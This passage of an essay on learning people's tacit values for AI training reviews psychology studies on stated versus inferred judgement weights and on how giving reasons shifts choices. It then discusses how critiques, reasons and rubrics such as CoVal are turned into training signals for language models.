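Researchers can check both stated and inferred weights by teaching people a rule whose true weights are known. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, had nine students estimate the prices of 100 imaginary diamonds. The students saw ratings for cut, colour, clarity and carat weight, and a computer showed them the correct price after each estimate. Each extra point for cut added 200 to the price, compared with 50 for colour, 100 for clarity and 400 for carat weight, and the computer added some random variation.

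After estimating the diamonds' values, the students said how important each feature was. Values based on these stated weights had a median correlation of 0.94 with those from the true rule, compared with 0.97 for weights inferred from the students' estimates and 0.76 for equal weights. But three of the nine students gave weights that didn't fit their own estimates. All three had learned the rule fairly well, yet they called cut the most important feature. John and Edwards suggest that these students may have been repeating a common belief about real diamonds.

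The results for the other six are good evidence that people can state what they have recently learned from clear feedback about four labelled features. They are weaker evidence about tacit values, which people often acquire over years without anyone telling them the right answer. In a second experiment, eight students learned rules with correlated features. The weights they stated matched the true rule almost perfectly for the four students whose features rose together, but generally less well for the four who faced trade-offs.

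Experience may make priorities harder to state. John and Edwards's review describes a 1972 study in which students and stockbrokers judged stocks. The average stated and inferred weights correlated at 0.79 for the students but only 0.34 for the brokers, perhaps because the brokers judged more automatically. In a 1971 study of job preferences, stated weights predicted judgements better than inferred weights did for inexperienced people, but worse for experienced people. Experience doesn't always have this effect, since the two brokers in Slovic's earlier study stated weights that agreed closely with one measure of their inferred weights. If it often does, a developer's best judges of condolence letters may give the least reliable accounts of what they look for.

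### Recognising one's own weights

People who can't state their weights accurately may still recognise them. Reilly and Doherty tested this with 77 students who had judged possible room-mates described by 6 or 12 features. The students picked out their own inferred weights from those of other students much more often than chance. Reilly and Doherty had found the same in 1989 with 40 students who judged job offers, even though those students' stated weights matched their inferred weights poorly.

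A student might recognise their own inferred weights by looking for the set closest to the weights they had stated. To test this, Reilly and Doherty calculated whose inferred weights were most similar to each student's stated weights. In the group that judged 12 realistically correlated features, this method did not reliably identify the right student, yet the students recognised their own inferred weights well. They may have known something about their priorities that their stated weights left out, but the evidence is limited because the group had only 18 students.

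Harries repeated the test with family doctors about ten months after they had made their judgements. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of weights, including their own, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For drugs that lower blood fats, 17 of 30 doctors picked their inferred weights and 18 of 30 picked their stated weights. For migraine drugs, 12 of 30 succeeded with each kind of weights. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, the published version of the study, stresses that doctors were no better at identifying their stated weights than their inferred ones.

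Failing to recognise their inferred weights doesn't show that doctors never knew them, because they may have forgotten them over the ten months or found the charts too alike to tell apart. Recognising weights doesn't prove self-knowledge either. Doctors who recognised their stated weights tended to have weights similar to everyone else's. Harries suggests that doctors may have picked charts that matched a generally approved way of prescribing, which would favour those whose own weights were conventional.

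The choice of alternatives also affects how hard the test is. Our reader could easily find a chart that favours restraint if the other 11 all favoured warmth, but would need much better self-knowledge to tell weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Someone convinced that they value warmth might also reject a correct chart that favours restraint. Developers who use language models to show people their inferred values face the same problems.

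Seeing one's own weights may not change much. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) report that people learn complex judgement tasks much better from feedback about weights than from being told the right answers. But Harries cites a 1992 experiment in which most of the benefit came from learning the correct weights for the task, and information about people's own weights added nothing. The participants either already knew their own weights or couldn't use the information. Condolence letters have no correct weights to teach, so a developer could show readers only their own weights or other people's.

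### The same contest in consumer research

Companies also want to know whether to ask customers what matters or infer it from their choices. In conjoint analysis, people rate or choose between complete product descriptions, such as laptops that differ in price, weight and battery life. Researchers then use a statistical model to infer how much each attribute contributes to those ratings or choices. In the self-explicated approach, people directly state how much they like each option for an attribute, such as a ten-hour battery life, and how important the attribute is.

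Neither approach is consistently better. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* compared several methods in a large national study and found that combinations of different tasks consistently predicted choices better than any single task. One such combination, adaptive conjoint analysis, starts with stated preferences and then asks people to compare pairs of products. It did better than ordinary conjoint analysis when people had no warm-up tasks, which suggests that some of its advantage may come from letting people practise. But other marketing researchers were surprised to find that stated weights alone predicted at least as well as stated weights combined with a conjoint exercise on each person's most important attributes.

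Conjoint analysis also needs many answers from each person, so researchers have tried adding information from people with similar tastes. Green and Helsen (1989), in *Cross-Validation Assessment of Alternatives to Individual-Level Conjoint Analysis*, tested two ways of doing this on real data. Neither predicted better than ordinary conjoint analysis of each person's own answers.

Stated weights may do well in consumer research partly because shoppers already have words for price and battery life. But a reader who can't explain why one text is better than another may never have thought of "restraint" as a quality. A form that lists restraint gives the reader a word they might not have found alone, so it tests only whether they can weigh that quality. Inferred weights have a similar limit, because a regression can estimate weights only for features the researcher has measured.

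Combining stated and inferred weights can also go wrong. If a developer averaged our reader's two sets, warmth and restraint would each get 0.5, and A and B would tie. The reader's clear preference would be lost because a mistaken statement got equal credit. To judge how much credit each set deserves, the developer could first test both against held-out choices, especially ones that involve trade-offs.

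## How giving reasons changes the judgement

Having to give reasons may change what people choose. If the reader of condolence messages must write down what is good and bad about A and B before picking one, they may pick a different message than they would have otherwise. A false explanation does little damage if a developer can discard it and keep the choice, but discarding it would not undo a change in the choice itself.

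### How reasons could move a judgement

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues describe how this might happen in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). Someone sees a Monet and likes it. When asked why, they may find it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a boring subject. They then adopt the lower opinion that these remarks imply. Later they stop analysing, forget the remarks, return to their usual way of looking at paintings, and like the Monet again.

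Suppose our reader looks for reasons and notices A's affectionate phrases, which are easy to quote. If this raises the weight on warmth from 0.2 to 0.6, A is worth 6.0 and B 5.4, and the reader picks A about 65% of the time instead of 14%. A few weeks later the reader prefers B again, but the developer has already trained a model on the choice of A.

An inaccurate reason doesn't always have this effect. If the reader likes B for its restraint but says that it is short and well written, the explanation is wrong but the choice stays the same, because both the real and the stated reasons favor B. The problem arises only when the reasons that are easiest to state favor the other option. Wilson and colleagues think this is unlikely with a can opener, since there are few plausible reasons for liking one and most of them are probably right.

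### Jams and university courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether giving reasons changes people's judgements by having 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had ranked from good to bad. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Everyone then rated the jams. The ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed the jams, but at only 0.11 for those who had. Newell and Shanks describe the procedure in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book *Open Minded*.

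In a second experiment, 243 students chose courses for the following semester. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did, the experts being students who had evaluated the courses. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons can focus people on the wrong criteria, whereas evaluating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. People who have to fill in ten separate scores on a feedback form before giving an overall verdict might therefore distinguish less clearly between the options, even if they never have to give a reason.

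Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for a matter of taste. Wilson and colleagues themselves ask what harm there is in preferring a different jam from the experts. This objection matters even more for tacit values, because a developer wants to know a particular reader's standard, and a reader whose judgement moves away from the experts' could be moving closer to that standard. The experiments are therefore better evidence that giving reasons changes judgements than that it makes them worse.

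### Five posters

The 1993 experiment judged people's choices by their own later satisfaction instead of by expert opinion. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous posters, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the experimenter then threw the sheet away. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. After everyone had rated the posters anonymously, the experimenter offered each woman one as a surprise gift and left the room while she took it. The posters were rolled up, so nobody could see which one she had.

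About 25 days later, a different experimenter phoned the women and reached 40 of them. They said whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The researchers converted the answers to standard scores, on which zero is average.

| | Control group | Gave reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the art posters (1–9) | 7.05 | 6.05 |
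| Average rating of the humorous posters (1–9) | 3.88 | 5.46 |
| Took home an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Later satisfaction | 0.26 | −0.26 |

The women's written reasons fit the proposed mechanism. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but nearly equal numbers for the art posters. The attitude implied by each woman's reasons also had an average correlation of 0.93 with her ratings. Those who gave reasons rated the poster they later chose at least as highly as the control group rated theirs, so their dissatisfaction seems to have developed after the choice.

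The two groups differed by 32 percentage points in how often they took an art poster, but with so few people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 53 points.

The evidence that people drifted back to their original taste is weaker still. The effect should be clearest among women who gave reasons and then took a humorous poster, but only six of them answered the later questions. They were the least satisfied group, at −0.45, but people may tire of a humorous poster after three weeks on the wall, however they chose it. Only one woman in the control group took a humorous poster, so there is almost nobody to compare the six with. The 14 women who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied than women in the control group who took one, averaging −0.10 compared with 0.23. Drifting back to an original taste doesn't explain this difference if giving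 reasons hadn't changed their choice, although some may have switched from one painting to the other.

A larger repeat of these experiments could settle some of this, but there seems to be no direct replication of any of them. FORRT, an open-science group, keeps a register of replication attempts, which doesn't list the jam and course experiments on its page for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* or the poster experiment on its page for the *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. The register covers only a small part of what these journals have published, so an unlisted replication may exist.

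### People who know the subject

Giving reasons had less effect on women who had taken more art courses. Among those who had taken few, it lowered the average rating of the art posters from 7.39 to 5.56 and raised that of the humorous posters from 3.63 to 6.08. Among those who had taken more, the average rating of the art posters hardly changed (6.25 without reasons and 6.50 with them), and that of the humorous posters rose by less than a point. Later satisfaction showed a similar pattern.

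This is suggestive at best, because the first eight women weren't asked about courses, which left 35 people in four groups, and the interactions between knowledge and giving reasons weren't statistically significant. But Wilson, Kraft and Dunn had found the same pattern for political opinions in 1989. Their explanation was that knowledgeable people's beliefs about a subject mostly point in the same direction, so whichever belief comes to mind supports the opinion they already have. In the poster experiment, the women who had studied art also gave more consistent reasons about the art posters.

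This can be consistent with the evidence that experienced stockbrokers stated their priorities less accurately than students did, because people can name the wrong features without changing their minds, as long as those features favour the same option. An experienced chaplain might give a poor account of why B is better and still choose B every time. If so, a developer could trust the chaplain's choices after asking for reasons, but would still have to test the reasons.

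### Describing a face

A year before the jam experiment, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported a similar effect on memory. People watched a video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick out the robber from a line-up. Those who had first described his face in words did 25 percentage points worse than those who had listed American states and their capitals. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this verbal overshadowing. Polanyi had used faces as an example of something we recognise without being able to say how, and in this experiment trying to describe a face seemed to make people worse at recognising it.

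*Registered replication report* (Alogna et al., 2014) repeated the experiment in many laboratories, with the methods fixed in advance. When people described the robber straight after the video and then did something else for 20 minutes, the description reduced correct identifications by 4 percentage points. When they described him after the 20 minutes, just before the line-up, the reduction was 16 points. So verbal overshadowing is real, but usually smaller than first reported and sensitive to timing. Swapping the two tasks changed both how fresh the memory was during the description and how soon the line-up followed, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

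The effect may not carry over to feedback, because judging a condolence letter, unlike picking from a line-up, has no right answer. If it does carry over, a form that asks for reasons immediately before the verdict resembles the more harmful arrangement.

People may not notice that giving reasons has affected their judgement. Sieck (1999) describes a 1995 experiment in which Wilson and Suzanne LaFleur asked people to analyse why they might or might not act in a certain way. This made them worse at predicting their own behaviour but more confident in their predictions. Someone who feels surer of a choice after explaining it may therefore be no better at predicting what they will prefer later.

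### Deliberation and steady preferences

If reasons pull people's attention towards different features on different occasions, deliberation should make their preferences less repeatable. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, tested this by asking people to rate the same items twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart. They told some people to think hard and find clear reasons before each rating, and others to go by their first impression. The figures below are the average change between the two ratings, on a 50-point scale:

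| What people rated | Number of people | Thought hard | First impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Jelly beans | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 |
| Flats described by nine features | 90 | 6.60 | 5.18 |
| Flats described by three features | 90 | 4.54 | 4.91 |

The jelly bean experiment also had a group with no instructions about how to decide. Their ratings changed by 3.44 points, about as much as those of people who went by first impressions. This suggests that thinking hard made people less consistent, not that the instruction to be quick made them more consistent. Deliberation had no clear effect on ratings of the simpler flats, which Nordgren and Dijksterhuis take as a sign that the problem is how people weigh many features at once.

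In a fifth experiment, everyone thought carefully about the Chinese characters. People who considered only symmetry changed their ratings less (5.61 points) than people who considered five features (7.25). The steadier ratings may not be better, since anyone can apply a rule about symmetry consistently, even if their taste has little to do with symmetry.

The differences are small, and most of the important comparisons only just reached statistical significance. The deliberation was also brief. In the first session, people who thought hard about the Chinese characters spent an average of 4.6 seconds on each, compared with 2.4 seconds for the others. These results provide little evidence about a reader who spends ten minutes on two letters.

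Dijksterhuis has also made the bolder claim that people make better complex decisions if they are distracted and think about the choice unconsciously. In one early experiment, 60% of people distracted by anagrams chose the best of four cars, compared with 25% of people who thought carefully. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction in any of its conditions. This result shows how easily small studies in this field can mislead, but it doesn't refute the poster experiment, in which nobody had to rely on unconscious thought while distracted.

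Poor conditions for thinking may explain some of the harm attributed to deliberation. In most of the car experiments, people saw the facts one at a time and then had to weigh them from memory. Newell and Shanks cite a 2008 study by John Payne and colleagues in which people who could think for as long as they liked did as well as those who were distracted. Only people who had to keep thinking for a fixed time did worse.

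### Newell and Shanks on the jam experiment

In an extract in The MIT Press Reader, Newell and Shanks accept that the students who gave reasons agreed less with the experts, but dispute what this shows about unconscious judgement. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, so the students could evidently say what their ratings were based on. They may also have thought the experimenters would check their ratings against their reasons, and made the two fit.

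The wish to look consistent explains the poster experiment less convincingly, because the women had seen their reasons go into the bin and nobody watched them take a poster. They may still have wanted to be consistent in their own eyes, but that would also change their choices, and a developer would record the changed choice whatever its cause.

A second objection is that the students' memories of the jams may have blurred together. Most of them tasted all five before explaining their reactions to any, so they may have relied on whatever was easiest to recall. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave their reasons for each jam straight after tasting it, and their ratings agreed better with the experts'. Five people are too few to be conclusive, but this is another reason to keep both letters on the screen while the reader explains.

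Newell and Shanks have also suggested that giving reasons may lead people to consider information they had overlooked. Eric Uhlmann disagrees in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, pointing out that they offer no evidence that this happens and asking why people would later be less satisfied if the new information had really changed their minds. One possible answer is that a reason can be genuine and still lose its appeal over time. For a developer, the choice made before explaining is the better evidence if reasons distract people from what they value, but the later choice may be better if reasons bring in something overlooked.

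### When reflection helps

Other research has found that reflection helps people report what they want. In *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences* (2014), John Hauser, Songting Dong and Min Ding studied people's preferences for cars and mobile phones. In varying order, participants made realistic decisions between detailed products in some tasks and described their preferences in their own words in another. One to three weeks later, they said which products they would consider buying. Their descriptions predicted these answers better if they had first worked through challenging decisions. Describing their preferences before that seemed to interfere, and later reflection didn't fully correct the problem.

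This finding is largely compatible with the poster result, although it looks like the opposite. People reflected by practicing decisions, which helped them describe their preferences. In both studies, putting preferences into words too early did harm. The shoppers also had words for the features they were learning about, whereas our reader might develop a steadier preference over fifty pairs of letters and still talk about warmth.

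The effect of reflection also depends on expertise. In a 2010 study that Newell and Shanks describe, doctors diagnosed complex cases either immediately or after a structured period of reflection. Reflection made experienced doctors about 50% more accurate but made novices less accurate. The experts could draw on facts that the novices hadn't learned. This fits the hint from the poster experiment that knowledge protects people, though a diagnosis is right or wrong in a way that a preference isn't.

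Asking people about a judgement doesn't always disturb it. Lagnado and colleagues (2006) had people predict outcomes from several labelled clues and, on every trial, rate how much they had relied on each clue. Giving these ratings didn't affect the accuracy of their predictions. However, people only had to report on clues that the researchers had already named, and they could learn from feedback. Wilson and colleagues also mention experiments in which focusing on feelings without explaining them didn't disrupt people's attitudes, which is one reason to distinguish requests for justification from thinking aloud.

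These results suggest that giving reasons is most likely to distort a judgement when people respond quickly to something complex, have few words for what caused the response, and lack the experience that would make their reasons agree. Reflection is more likely to help when the important features have names, the facts are available, and people have practised making the decision. Judging condolence letters resembles the first case, while checking them for factual errors is closer to the second.

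### Judging first or explaining first

When the reader chooses first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't affect that choice. The explanation is the weak point, because the reader already knows which message to defend. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, a reply to their critics, Shanks and Newell concede that people may construct what they report after a decision, and that even when people report their knowledge at the time, it is hard to establish that this knowledge caused the decision. Taking longer over the choice might improve the explanation. In *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, Beauvais (2024) found that people justified correct answers to reasoning problems more soundly after deliberating than after answering quickly, in two of three tasks. But unlike a preference between letters, those problems have a logical principle that counts as the right reason.

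Asking readers to choose before they explain may keep the explanation from influencing only the first choice in a session. A reader who has just praised the warmth of one message may look for warmth in the next pair, and one who expects to justify every choice may start to favour whatever is easiest to defend. To avoid this, a developer could collect all the choices in a session before mentioning reasons, then return to a random sample of pairs and ask about them with both messages on the screen. By then, however, the reader may have forgotten the original reaction and form a new one on rereading. Asking some readers for reasons after every choice and others for choices alone would show whether explaining changes later choices.

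Readers who explain before choosing may notice things they would miss at a glance, such as a condolence message that gets the dead man's name wrong. They may already have a preference when they start writing, but they haven't yet committed to an answer. Explaining first suits tasks where careful checking matters more than a first impression. The danger with tacit values is that the choice may shift towards whatever the reader can put into words.

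That shift would be hard to detect because the explanations and choices would agree. In the poster experiment, reasons matched the ratings that followed them almost perfectly, yet the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choices a few weeks later. A developer who tested explanations only on choices made right after them could get an excellent result and still have the wrong standard. The held-out judgements should include some from sessions where nobody asked for reasons.

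A developer can also ask for a choice, then an explanation, then a second choice, and keep both choices. Suppose our reader first picks B, writes about warmth and then switches to A. The developer could present the pair again a few weeks later without asking for reasons. If the reader returns to B, the switch was probably temporary. If the reader still picks A, they may have learned something from the explanation, or may simply remember their last answer. New pairs that set warmth against restraint would help separate these possibilities, because the reader would have no earlier answer to remember.

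## Written explanations and criteria as training data

A developer can train a model directly on a reader's choice, but has to convert a written explanation, such as "it tells the family how they ought to feel", into something a model can learn from. The explanation can serve as a critique that guides a rewrite, a reason that identifies which feature a reward model should credit, or a criterion that a language model checks in new responses.

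### Critiques that guide a revision

Early work used critiques to improve bad responses, then trained a model to imitate the results. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-3 summarize Reddit posts, then asked annotators to describe the most important fault in each summary. The language model used each critique to write five revisions and picked the one that seemed to follow it best. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to produce that revision when given only the post, so the critique influenced the trained model only through the revised summary.

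After training on 5,000 revisions, the model's summaries beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons. A model trained to imitate the human summaries won 28.9%, but the standard errors were 1.7 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Training a reward model on pairwise choices and using it to pick the best of 64 summaries worked better than any of the imitation methods. Combining that step with training on revisions raised the win rate to 50.8%, about level with the human writers. This suggests that critiques and choices contained partly different information, although evaluators judged the combined method separately, against a different set of summaries.

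The critiques explain only part of the improvement. Evaluators preferred revisions made without a critique to the original 59.4% of the time. With a critique the figure was 63.9%, and picking the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. Even then, the revision fixed the annotator's main complaint only 57.4% of the time. Today's models follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did. Researchers still use critiques to guide imitation, as in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026).

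A model that follows critiques faithfully can make a message worse when the critique is wrong. Suppose our reader, who believes that warmth matters most, calls message B too cool. A faithful revision might raise its warmth from 5 to 8 and lower its restraint from 6 to 4. Its value by the reader's own hidden standard would then fall from 5.8 to 4.8. A developer could catch the mistake by showing the reader both versions, unlabelled, and asking which is better, since the reader would pick the original about 73% of the time.

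### Reasons that tell a reward model what to credit

A reason can also help settle which of several differences explains a choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a box big enough for some toys. If the big box is always red and the small one always blue, a reward model can predict every choice by learning to prefer red. Adding the reason "because it picks up the large box" rules out color as the explanation.

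Their method represents each recording of the robot's behaviour as a list of numbers, φ. A language model turns the reason into another list of the same length, ψ, which serves as a direction. The method then splits the recording into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

part along the reason = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

remainder = φ − part along the reason

The part along the reason and the remainder both contribute to the recording's total score. Training adjusts the model so that the part along the reason predicts the person's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The strict version requires the remainder to score the two options about equally, while a looser version only requires its scores to differ less than those of the part along the reason. A further penalty prevents the part along the reason from accounting for the whole score.

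In the condolence example, if A is twice as long as B, an ordinary reward model might attribute the choice of B to brevity. If the reader adds "because it gives the family space", the method attributes the choice to restraint and gives length less weight. The strict version would also discourage giving weight to warmth, even though the reader cares about it a little. The looser version lets warmth count for more.

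Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In each training task the larger cube always had the same colour, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. All the methods were nearly perfect before the swap. After the swap, an ordinary reward model identified the preferred behaviour 60% of the time when the task was to pick up the larger cube, and the strict version did so 82% of the time. When the task was to place the cube, the figures were 82% and 94%. The looser version did little better than the ordinary model in these tests. On a new task in another simulation, the strict version raised accuracy from 55% to 66%, and the looser one raised it to 63%. Reasons also helped when only a quarter of the choices came with one.

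None of the reasons came from people. In the cube experiments, each reason was the phrase "the cube is larger" or one of 16 paraphrases. In the other experiments, a program drew the reason from the known components of the reward, favouring those that had contributed most to the choice. Applied to our reader's choice of B over A, the same rule would give restraint as the reason about 95% of the time, whereas the reader says "warmth". The experiments therefore measure how much correct reasons help, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

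A wrong reason could damage the model. If the reader picks B and gives "warmth" as the reason, training pushes the model to attribute the choice to warmth, although B is three points cooler than A. The model might learn that warmth is bad, or it might learn to represent restrained messages as warm. The second error would harm its predictions less, but it would mislead anyone who used the model to infer the reader's values. Before relying on people's reasons, a developer could train one reward model with them and one without, and compare how well the two predict held-out choices.

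### Criteria as a scoring sheet

The third approach uses general statements instead of comments on one response. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe how a rubric becomes a reward. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for things to avoid. A language model acting as grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks:

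score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Suppose the rubric for condolence messages gives a weight of 8 to "leaves the family room for their own feelings" and 2 to "expresses affection". Message A meets only the second and scores 0.2, B meets only the first and scores 0.8, and C meets both and scores 1. This is the right order, but the reader's stated weights would put A above B. The yes-or-no marks also lose detail. A message with restraint 6 and no warmth would tie with B, although its hidden value is a point lower.

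Rubrics written by people can be a better training signal than an overall score. Rezaei and colleagues trained a small language model on general-purpose prompts, each with about ten human-written criteria. The trained model won 62.2% of comparisons judged by another language model. It won 51.3% when the training signal was instead a language model's overall grade for each response, and 52.8% when a language model wrote the rubrics. In *RubricBench* (2026), people who judged pairs of responses with human-written rubrics picked the right one 92% of the time, but only 61% with model-written rubrics. But in both cases, the useful criteria were ones that people could put into words.

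### CoVal

OpenAI has collected rankings and criteria from the same people. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and gave each person up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, people first ranked four responses that a language model had written to represent different views of the ideal answer. They then saw six criteria that a response might meet and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant "do this", a negative rating meant "avoid this", and a rating further from zero meant the person cared more. They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants didn't see.

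After cleaning the data, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which they released in two versions. The full version keeps every usable criterion, an average of 15.4 per prompt, even where they conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another calls for Islamic context. The core version merges duplicates and keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. A response can meet all of these, but Hitzig and colleagues point out that they tend to reflect the dominant views among the participants.

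A developer can use the criteria to see why two models score differently. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. A GPT-5 chat model met two of the four core criteria, while a GPT-5 reasoning model met all four. The reasoning model's response encouraged the parent to express unconditional love, and it offered conversation starters and a short script. A ranking alone would have left open other explanations, such as length or confidence. Anyone who thinks a model shouldn't recommend unconditional love can remove that criterion and see whether the order of the models changes. The criteria explain the difference in score, but they don't show whether people would prefer the reasoning model's response for those reasons.

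### How well the criteria predict rankings

Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics on new responses to 140 of the prompts. Of the 982 participants, 685 had taken part in the first study. Each person ranked three responses to a prompt: the crowd's original favourite, a rewrite that added criteria from the full rubric, and a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

When two responses had different rubric scores, individuals preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking. The full and core versions did almost equally well. Large differences in score predicted people's choices much more reliably than small ones, which did only slightly better than chance.

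A success rate of about 60%, where guessing would give 50%, is better than it sounds because people also disagree with each other. A rubric makes the same prediction for everyone, so this disagreement limits its accuracy, just as one person's inconsistency limits a reward model's. If two people typically agree 60% of the time, no shared rubric can match more than about 72% of individual choices. The limit is about 66% with 55% agreement and about 82% with 70% agreement.

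Hitzig and colleagues show the agreement between their raters on a chart but don't give the number in the text. Other studies suggest that agreement varies widely. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators agreed on 70% of the summaries that were checked. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubrics with pairwise preferences, annotators preferred the higher-quality response 66.9% of the time, but two annotations agreed only 55.3% of the time. Some of CoVal's errors on individual choices must therefore come from disagreement between people. The 75% figure is higher partly because averaging many rankings cancels out individual differences.

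The 75% may also overstate the rubrics' accuracy, because one of the three responses had been rewritten to satisfy them. On the four original responses, the full rubrics matched the crowd's order for only 61% of pairs, and the core rubrics for 58%. The people who supplied the criteria had just ranked those same responses, which should have made prediction easier. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of responses are too different for a straightforward comparison.

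The rubrics predicted new participants' choices about as well as returning participants' choices, which suggests that they captured opinions many people share. The study didn't test whether a person's own criteria predict that person's choices better than the crowd's criteria do. Its data could be used to test this, since each participant both ranked responses and rated criteria. If the crowd's criteria did just as well, people's own statements would have added little about their individual standards.

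### Criteria that were too subjective to keep

Before building the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unusable criteria. Some were just reactions, such as "I like this". Others were unclear, irrelevant to the prompt, or hard to apply because they were too subjective or contradicted themselves.

This cleaning makes practical sense. If graders can't agree on whether a response meets a criterion, the score is mostly noise. Removing "I like this" also loses little, because the person's ranking already shows which response they liked.

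The excessively subjective criteria are a more serious loss. Our reader might write that a condolence letter "should sound like someone who knows when to stop talking". A grader would struggle with that, but it may be the closest the reader can get to naming restraint. Deleting it would leave only what the reader could say more precisely, perhaps that the letter should be affectionate. Hitzig and colleagues give only one example from this category, the contradictory "be neutral and take a position on one side", so it is hard to tell how many meaningful criteria the filter removed.

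A developer could compare how well the rubrics predict the rankings of people whose criteria were filtered out and people who lost none. If the predictions are worse for the first group, the filter has probably removed something that mattered to them. A developer could also keep a vague criterion, such as "knows when to stop talking", and ask the reader which of several letters fits it. The examples would give the grader something to apply without requiring the reader to define the criterion better.

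### What text shows that scores hide

Even a vague written answer can show a difference that scores would hide. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Many just asked for facts. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. A smaller group referred to scientific methods such as peer review, and some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

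People who all rate "truthfulness" 10 out of 10 might still want different answers to a question about vaccines. A developer who had only the ratings would see a consensus. Pairwise choices between suitable answers could expose the disagreement, but the developer would first have to know that it was worth testing for.

Written explanations can also show that a preference has conditions. One person wanted a model that "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". If that person chose a cool response in one comparison and a chatty one in another, the choices alone might look inconsistent. People also disagreed about human-like behaviour. Of the 15% who mentioned it, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings.

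Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such differences. They didn't train one, so they show how varied the requests are but not how much of that variety training would lose. The answers were short, averaging 40 words, and recorded whatever came to mind first. People may not mention a quality they care about if they take it for granted. Sorting the answers into values also required interpretation, and two people who independently sorted a sample agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49.

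The researchers also read 50 of the participants' conversations with language models. In two of them, the participant had picked the response with the most factual mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, and these participants may have cared about truth but not noticed the mistakes. A reward model trained on such choices would still learn to favour inaccurate responses, whereas a developer who read the written request for truthfulness would at least know to check the facts.

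Comments are also useful where disagreement is a matter of taste. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 28 creative professionals to judge AI-generated advertisements, brand images, videos, web pages and desktop apps. The professionals chose between pairs of outputs, rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked, and explained their judgements in writing. Scores for one advertisement's look ranged from 1 to 4. An average of about 2.5 would describe neither the opinion of the reviewer who found it "editorial and stylish" nor that of the reviewer who called it heavy and cheap-looking.

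The comments also help explain changes in agreement. For advertisements, agreement (Kendall's W) rose from 0.345 for early ideas to 0.549 for nearly finished work. Over the same stages, the share of comments mentioning typography rose from 3% to about 34%, which suggests that the professionals were increasingly applying a shared standard. For web pages, agreement fell from 0.484 to 0.333. By the last stage, all the pages worked well enough, and people more often explained their choices by personal preference. Without the comments, a developer might have attributed the lower agreement to carelessness.

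These figures are uncertain because only about five people judged each type of work, and random rankings by five people would give an average W of about 0.2. People also don't always state their underlying standard in the comments. One professional wrote about judging by "personal opinion and taste of what looks the best in my eyes". A developer can infer from this that people will disagree, but not what this person's taste is. Another preferred images with a "sense of life", which is closer to a criterion, though other people might see life in different images.

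### Vague words and agreement between graders

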